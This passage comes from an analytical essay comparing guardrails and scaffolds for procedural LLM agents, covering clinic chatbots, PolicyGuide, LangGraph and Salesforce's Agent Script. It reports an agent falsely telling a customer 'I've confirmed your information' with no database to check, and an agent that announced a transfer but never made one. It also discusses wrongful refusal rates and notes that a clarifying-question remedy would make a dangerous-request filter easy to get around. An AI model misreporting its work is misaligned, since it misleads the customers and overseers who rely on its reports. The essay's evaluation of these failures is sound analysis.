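The gentlest remedy is for the clinic's chatbot to respond to a flagged message with a clarifying question, such as "Is this about your catheter?", instead of refusing it. If nine in ten wrongly flagged messages then got through, wrongful refusals would fall from 47.5 to about 5 per 1,000 messages. But the chatbot would have to ask the question after nearly one message in ten, and some people with off-topic questions would say yes. That hardly matters if they want a recipe, but the same approach would make a filter for dangerous requests easy to get around.

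The clinic could also make the filter less strict. With a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% catch rate, it would wrongly refuse 9.5 messages instead of 47.5 but miss 10 off-topic messages instead of 2.5. That tradeoff is good if the missed messages are about football but not if they ask for drug doses, so it makes sense to use a strict filter for dangerous subjects and a lenient one for the rest.

A system can easily explain a refusal if it has identified the rule that the message broke, but a filter that outputs only "off-topic" doesn't identify the rule. A developer could run a separate check for each rule and write a fixed explanation for each. NeMo Guardrails now supports several such checks, each with its own prompt. But more checks produce more false alarms. Five checks that each wrongly flag 1% of messages, independently of one another, would together block 4.9%.

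Sometimes a guardrail turns away a question because of a technical fault. According to NVIDIA, the newer engine now distinguishes a message that broke a rule from a check that failed to run, so a developer can tell the patient to try again in a minute instead of implying that the question was improper. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for an earlier version also describe custom refusals in different languages, which help the patient read the reply but are little help if the filter blocks the language itself.

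*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant whose filters block messages that are not in English and requests for products it isn't authorised to discuss. Its developers test the filters on harmless messages as well as attacks, which can reveal false alarms before customers encounter them. When the assistant detects signs that a customer is vulnerable, or the customer wants to end the chat, it can direct them to a specialist team's phone line.

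Handing over to a person is the most complete remedy, because a nurse can answer questions the designer left out. It also takes the most staff time. If the clinic passed every flagged message to a nurse, the nurse would receive 95 of every 1,000 messages, about half of them off-topic. Outside working hours, there may be nobody to answer them. The nurses in the PICC study also pointed out that if a chatbot hands over too readily, patients may skip it and phone the hospital.

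Partial help needs no staff, but the model has to write more of the reply, which gives it more chances to invent advice. The system could avoid most of this risk by splitting the message about the chewed drainage bag into parts, as CALM does when it turns one message into several commands. Code could record the temperature and start the fever instructions in approved wording, then add that the chatbot can't advise on dogs. To do this, the system has to look for symptoms before it applies the topic filter. The model that looks for them would then read every message, including attempts at prompt injection, so the code should only let it record symptoms.

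## Procedure in the prompt or in code

Each of these remedies adds code around the model. A developer could instead remove most of the code, give a strong model the whole procedure as text and rely on it to track its own progress. Two groups tested this in 2026, and their results conflict. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, found that a model did better with a whole flowchart in its prompt than with code feeding it one step at a time. Kang and colleagues found that a flowchart in the prompt helped an agent only a little in two fields and made it much worse in a third. The agent improved more when a second model tracked its progress through the same flowchart.

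### One flowchart, two agents

Dennis and colleagues wrote three procedures as flowcharts: booking a trip, fixing problems with Zoom, and handling an insurance claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent throughout. Claude Sonnet also played the customers, without seeing the flowcharts.

The prompt-only agent received the entire flowchart as text and worked out for itself which step it had reached. The scaffolded agent ran on LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as graphs. Code kept track of the current node and gave the model only that node's instructions. Wherever the flowchart branched, the code made an extra model call to pick the branch.

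Each agent had 200 conversations per domain. Claude Sonnet scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told which agent had produced it. Task success meant following the procedure through to one of its endings, and a conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less on this quality.

| Domain | Nodes | Decision points | Failures, prompt-only | Failures, scaffold | Cost per conversation, prompt-only | Cost per conversation, scaffold |
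|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 14 | 3 | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom | 14 | 3 | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance | 55 | 6 | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The prompt-only agent cost 30% to 40% more than the scaffold because every call included the whole flowchart, although it made fewer calls (10.0 per insurance conversation, compared with 17.3). These costs seem to assume the full price for repeated text, which many developers no longer pay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, for example, lists repeated input at a tenth of the normal price. The insurance flowchart is about 4,000 tokens long, so a similar discount would save nearly 10 cents per conversation and make the prompt-only agent cheaper. The scaffold would benefit less because its instructions change from node to node.

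The scaffolded travel agent often ended the conversation too early or went back and forth between assessing the request and collecting information. In one case it asked the same question three times before offering any options. In insurance, wrong branches made the agent skip or repeat phases. One customer whose car had hit a deer had to give the same details again and never got a settlement.

The design may explain the repetition. At a decision point, one model call wrote the reply and another picked the branch, and nothing made the two agree. If the reply had already asked for the travel dates and the code then moved to a node for collecting information, the agent could easily ask for them again.

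Two of the published examples are less convincing. Dennis and colleagues present one travel conversation as a case of lost context, because the scaffolded agent treated €2,600 as the total budget for four friends and the customer then said it was per person. But the customer had earlier called it "€2600 total for 4 people", so the agent hadn't lost any context. In the Zoom example, both agents told the customer to check the browser's microphone permission. One simulated customer found it switched off and solved the problem, while the other replied that Chrome already had permission. Such luck should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so it doesn't explain the difference in failure rates, but it makes single transcripts poor evidence of what the scaffold did wrong.

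### The second judge

A Claude judge might give higher scores to text that Claude wrote freely than to text that Claude wrote from a template. Dennis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations with the same instructions. The prompt-only agent still did significantly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the scaffold in none.

However, the difference in how natural the agents sounded almost disappeared, as did the difference in graceful handling, which covers changes of mind and ambiguous messages, in two of the three domains. For graceful handling, GPT-4.1 gave the prompt-only agent 3.44 and the scaffold 3.49 in Zoom support, and 4.00 and 4.13 in insurance. Of the five scores, this one comes closest to measuring brittleness, so the study is much better evidence that this scaffold lost its place in the procedure than that it handled digressions badly.

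The instructions capped graceful handling at 3 when nothing difficult happened, and GPT-4.1 seems to have applied this cap more strictly than Claude. That would penalise an agent whose conversations went smoothly. Claude scored more generously, giving the prompt-only agent an average of 5.00 for naturalness in all three domains, although its instructions said that a 5 should be rare. The failure rates in the table come from Claude's scores. Dennis and colleagues give none based on GPT-4.1's scores, but its average scores for task success were closer together in every domain.

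### How routing errors compound

Routing errors build up over a conversation. If a router picks the right branch 97% of the time at each of six decision points, and its errors are independent, it gets every branch right in only about 83% of conversations (0.97⁶). These figures are illustrative, since the study does not report routing accuracy. The scaffold's failure rate in insurance is also 17%, but this is a coincidence. The average numbers of calls and turns imply only about four routing calls per insurance conversation, because most customers do not pass through every decision point.

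Compounding can't be the whole explanation either. The scaffold failed more often on the travel procedure than on the insurance procedure, which has twice as many decision points.

The prompt-only agent also has to choose branches, so its errors can add up. But its prompt contains the whole flowchart, so it can detect on the next turn that it took a wrong branch. The scaffolded agent's prompt contains only the instructions for the node it has reached, which may be the wrong one. If an agent with 97% accuracy at each branch corrected half its wrong choices, about 91% of conversations would end up on the right path instead of 83%.

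### A second model that keeps the place

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide, which leaves the agent in charge of the conversation and gives it advice. They tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, an online shop and a telephone company. The agent runs on GPT 5.4. Its prompt contains the company's written policy, and it has tools that can look up or change records.

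Before the agent answers each message, a second GPT 5.4 model, the verifier, reads the conversation, the policy and a flowchart that GPT 5.4 made from the policy in advance. The verifier starts at the customer's last recorded position and moves forward to the first step that the conversation hasn't yet satisfied. It then gives the agent its next step, such as looking up the account before discussing a new plan. Code stores the position for the next turn. The verifier accepts what customers say about their own choices and consent, but requires a tool result for facts that affect eligibility.

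Most of this advice isn't binding. The code blocks the first unauthorised change to a record after each customer message and gets a correction from the verifier, but the agent can ignore the correction and make the same change by trying again.

The researchers ran every task four times and reported Pass^4, the share of tasks in which all four attempts succeeded. The general formula for a task with c successes in n attempts is:

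Pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes. When n and k are both 4, the result is 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Pass^4 is therefore much stricter than an ordinary success rate. If an agent had an 80% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, its Pass^4 would be 0.41. The unguided shop agent succeeded in 80% of attempts but had a Pass^4 of 0.596, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

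| Domain | Tasks | Policy rules that depend on order | Pass^4, unguided | Pass^4, PolicyGuard | Pass^4, PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 2 of 43 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 114 | 1 of 28 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 114 | 27 of 50 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

PolicyGuide made a very large difference in telecom. In retail it gained only two tasks out of 114, which could easily be chance.

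*PolicyGuard*, by the same three researchers, describes an earlier system whose second model intervenes only when the agent is about to change a record. This helped with the airline's rules but made almost no difference in telecom, where many steps, such as turning off airplane mode, take place on the customer's phone and change no record.

Review also seems to work better when a separate model call with its own instructions does it. The GPT 5.4 agent's airline score rose by 4 points when it reviewed its own proposed changes against the same policy and checklist, and by 12 points with PolicyGuard.

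### The same graph without the second model

Kang and colleagues also tested a setup similar to Dennis and colleagues' prompt-only agent. They put PolicyGuide's flowchart in the agent's prompt and removed the verifier and the stored position. In retail and telecom, they used smaller sets of 40 tasks.

| Version | Pass^4, retail | Pass^4, telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 0.575 | 0.250 |
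| Flowchart in the agent's prompt | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with the written policy but no flowchart | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| PolicyGuide, with verifier and flowchart | 0.725 | 0.675 |

In telecom, the flowchart and the verifier each helped the agent complete only three or four more tasks when used alone, but 17 more when used together. In retail, the agent completed nine fewer tasks with the flowchart in its prompt. Kang and colleagues don't explain this drop. The retail flowchart has 104 nodes, although the policy has only 28 rules and just one depends on order, so the agent may have had to read a lot of text that it mostly didn't need. PolicyGuide gained 15 points on the 40 retail tasks but less than 2 on all 114, so the small sets give only a rough idea of the size of these effects.

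The flowchart changed how the telecom agent worked. Two of the researchers wrote rules for the correct order of steps, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and checked 160 attempts with each version against them.

| Version | Successful attempts | Successful and in the proper order |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 79 | 28 |
| Flowchart in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

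With the flowchart in its prompt, the agent did not succeed more often, but it followed the proper order in more than twice as many of its successes. A judge who scored how well the agent followed the procedure might have seen a great improvement that would not have shown up in a check of the final result.

PolicyGuide's verifier adds between $0.34 and $0.56 to the cost of each conversation. With PolicyGuide, a simulated retail conversation takes more than three minutes instead of 35 seconds. In 10 of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecom attempts, the verifier mistakenly directed the agent to transfer the customer to a person even though the policy included a repair. In the other eight, the agent told the customer that a transfer was needed but never made one.

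### Why the results conflict

The agents in the LangGraph study only talked, while those on τ²-bench used tools. Dennis and colleagues accept that scaffolds may still be useful for agents that work with databases and other outside systems. But the retail agent used tools and gained almost nothing on the full set of tasks. In JourneyBench, a scaffold with tools didn't help GPT-4o when everything went well.

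In a larger test with tools, Schabert and Peters (*One Step at a Time*, 2026) gave four models 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, over 15,475 trials. In each trial, the model received either the whole procedure in its prompt or one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the model had reported on the current one. Going step by step lowered the accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 points. Giving a model tools is therefore not enough to make hiding the rest of the procedure worthwhile.

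Whether steps must follow a set order explains more. PolicyGuide helped most in telecom, where more than half the rules depend on order. However, this compares only three domains, and the telecom agent also had the most room to improve. The insurance procedure also has a fixed order, but the scaffold did worse than the prompt there. So the need for order may explain where a good scaffold helps, but it can't explain why LangGraph made results worse.

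The most convincing explanation is how much of the procedure the model could see. The LangGraph agent apparently had the conversation so far, but it had instructions for only one node. PolicyGuide's agent had the whole policy as well as the advice. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more directly in *Compile, Then Page*. They turned a bank's rules into a program and ran it with code that showed the model only the part it was working on, about 570 characters instead of 10,000. This helped their stronger models. But a version that put the current part first and left the whole program below it produced much of the same improvement in refusing forbidden requests. Pointing to the current step therefore seems to matter more than hiding the others.

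LangGraph's code also did little more than store the current position, and a model call chose every branch. In JourneyBench, code read the tool results and picked the next node, so the model couldn't misread them. Dennis and colleagues' scaffold limited what the model saw but didn't make its routing reliable. They argue that the same failures would occur in any system that gives instructions for one node at a time and has a model choose the next node. That is plausible, but many scaffolds don't work that way, and the claim in their paper's title is much broader.

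The two studies also measured success differently. Dennis and colleagues' judge read transcripts, whereas τ²-bench checks the final state of the database as well as what the agent said. A transcript can look complete even when the agent hasn't done the work. In the prompt-only version of the deer claim, the agent told the customer, "I've confirmed your information", although it had no database to check. The judge gave this conversation 5 out of 5 for task success.

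Schabert and Peters measured how often something similar happens when agents do have tools. When the procedure for checking business customers was in the prompt, the models reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without the required checks. When a server gave them one step at a time, the share was at most 8%. Part of this improvement follows from the design, since a model can't see the next step until it has reported on the current one. The researchers also counted a model as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. When they required every expected tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse with the server than with the prompt.

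Each team also has some interest in its result. Four of the five researchers on Dennis's team work at i14. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis (2026) promotes a third approach, which trains a small model on the procedure so that it needs neither a scaffold nor a long prompt, and cites the LangGraph comparison as part of the evidence for it. Kang and colleagues designed the system they tested, and one of them also works at the company DeepAuto.ai. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to models and has its own toolkit for building agents. No independent team appears to have repeated either main comparison.

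### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Dennis and colleagues suggest that models "may have outgrown the scaffolding", and several results point that way. Ministral 3 8B, the smallest model in Schabert and Peters' test, gained 6.5 points from receiving one step at a time, on a score that counts only correct answers that followed the procedure. PolicyGuard raised the airline score by 16 points for the small GPT 5.4-mini, 12 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best score without help. PolicyGuide also raised Sonnet's score by only 6 points, or three tasks out of 50.

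A model's settings can matter as much as its size. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 succeeds in 98.9% of τ²-bench's telecom tasks when it reasons as long as it can before answering, and in 64.3% when it doesn't reason first. Kang and colleagues' unguided GPT 5.4 agent succeeded in 38.4% of attempts, and PolicyGuide raised this to 86.6%. The test conditions may have differed, for example in the prompts or the simulated customers. But if the figures are roughly comparable, the model succeeds more often with long reasoning than with PolicyGuide.

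This is a serious problem for PolicyGuide's most impressive result, because much of the gain may come from compensating for an agent that answered too quickly. But the verifier's extra thinking is not enough by itself to produce the gain, since a verifier with only the written policy helped little. OpenAI's score also doesn't measure whether the agent followed the steps in order, so a scaffold could still be useful where the order matters.

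Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The table gives the share of 125 banking tasks that four of their six models passed.

| Model | Official rules in the prompt | Whole program in the prompt | Program shown one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

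Showing one part at a time clearly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and harmed the two weak models. Qwen3.7-Plus's gain on these tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but its gain across all seven domains in the study was clear.

The weak models probably did worse because they had the extra work of issuing commands to enter a part of the program, return from it with evidence or choose a branch. Code updated its record from these commands. Schabert and Peters' server required only a report on the current step. A scaffold can therefore help a weak model when code tracks the current step, but it may harm the same model when the model has to do the tracking. Yu and colleagues recommend testing whether a model keeps its records reliably before switching to one part of the program at a time. The robot-guidance study also had mixed results. Its scaffold helped the smallest model with vague input but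 hurt it with uncertain operators.

The wording of the procedure can matter more than where it is kept. Schabert and Peters rewrote the original procedures to name the exact tool for each step, give decision thresholds and cover unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83% with the procedure still in the prompt. Moving the rewritten procedure to the server lowered accuracy to 78%. Adding words such as "MUST" had little effect without the other changes. Yu and colleagues' rewriting also helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini considerably, but it did not help Qwen3.7-Plus.

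A clinic could make this kind of change to its fever check in an afternoon, by replacing "Ask about fever" with "Ask for the highest reading in the last 24 hours. If the patient has no thermometer, ask about shivering." The new procedure would be better whether the clinic used a scaffold or a prompt.

Besides improving accuracy, a scaffold can make an agent easier to audit. With the procedure in its prompt, Ministral 3 8B used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and 44 for one of them. That variation would make it hard for an auditor to predict what the agent will do next or to confirm that it did what it should. The server also records each step, which helped Schabert and Peters find mistakes in the procedures themselves.

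None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The trend in accuracy suggests that those models would gain less from a scaffold, but a high average can still hide occasional failures on the most important step.

### Salesforce returns to fixed steps

While researchers were questioning scaffolds, Salesforce, one of the largest sellers of business software, was adding one to Agentforce, its platform for building customer service agents. Salesforce (2025) introduced Agent Script, a language for writing an agent's fixed steps alongside instructions for the model. The new version of Agentforce became generally available in February 2026.

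Salesforce acknowledges that in the earlier version, the model made every decision during the conversation, and the same request could lead to different actions. Agents lost track of details when a conversation strayed, and they sent customers back to completed steps. *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* adds that Salesforce's own first agents didn't always behave as intended, "even with detailed prompts".

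In Agent Script, code controls when a tool becomes available. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit, and hides the transfer tool from the model until every check has passed. If the amount is too high, the model explains the customer's options, but it can't change the limit. Salesforce also warns developers never to let the model set the variable that unlocks a tool, because access would then depend on the model's judgement again.

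The new version can still get stuck calling the same tool repeatedly if the tool remains available after the agent has used it and the model isn't told to stop. To prevent this, the developer has to write code that makes the tool unavailable after its first use.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, The Decoder's summary of that report, quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." The executives complained of ignored instructions and of agents that lost focus when users asked distracting questions.

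Salesforce's experience is weaker evidence against prompt-only agents than it may seem. Salesforce says its earlier agents based each decision only on the user's most recent message and kept no lasting record of the conversation, whereas Dennis and colleagues' prompt-only agent received the whole conversation and procedure. The forgotten details and repeated steps are to be expected from an agent without either, and they closely resemble the LangGraph agent's failures. Salesforce also has a new product to sell, although it had promoted the earlier version too.

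Rasa has been moving in the opposite direction, from flows written entirely in code to procedures written mostly in prose. The two companies have ended up with similar designs, in which the model handles most of the conversation and code enforces the steps that developers mark as essential.

They may still disagree about how many steps are essential, which depends on how many failures a business can accept. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, quotes Salesforce's position that in financial services or healthcare, "90% consistency is not okay." Dennis and colleagues' prompt-only agent completed the procedure in 88.5% of travel conversations and 95% of insurance claims. At the insurance agent's rate, a clinic's agent would fail to complete the procedure properly for 50 of every 1,000 patients.
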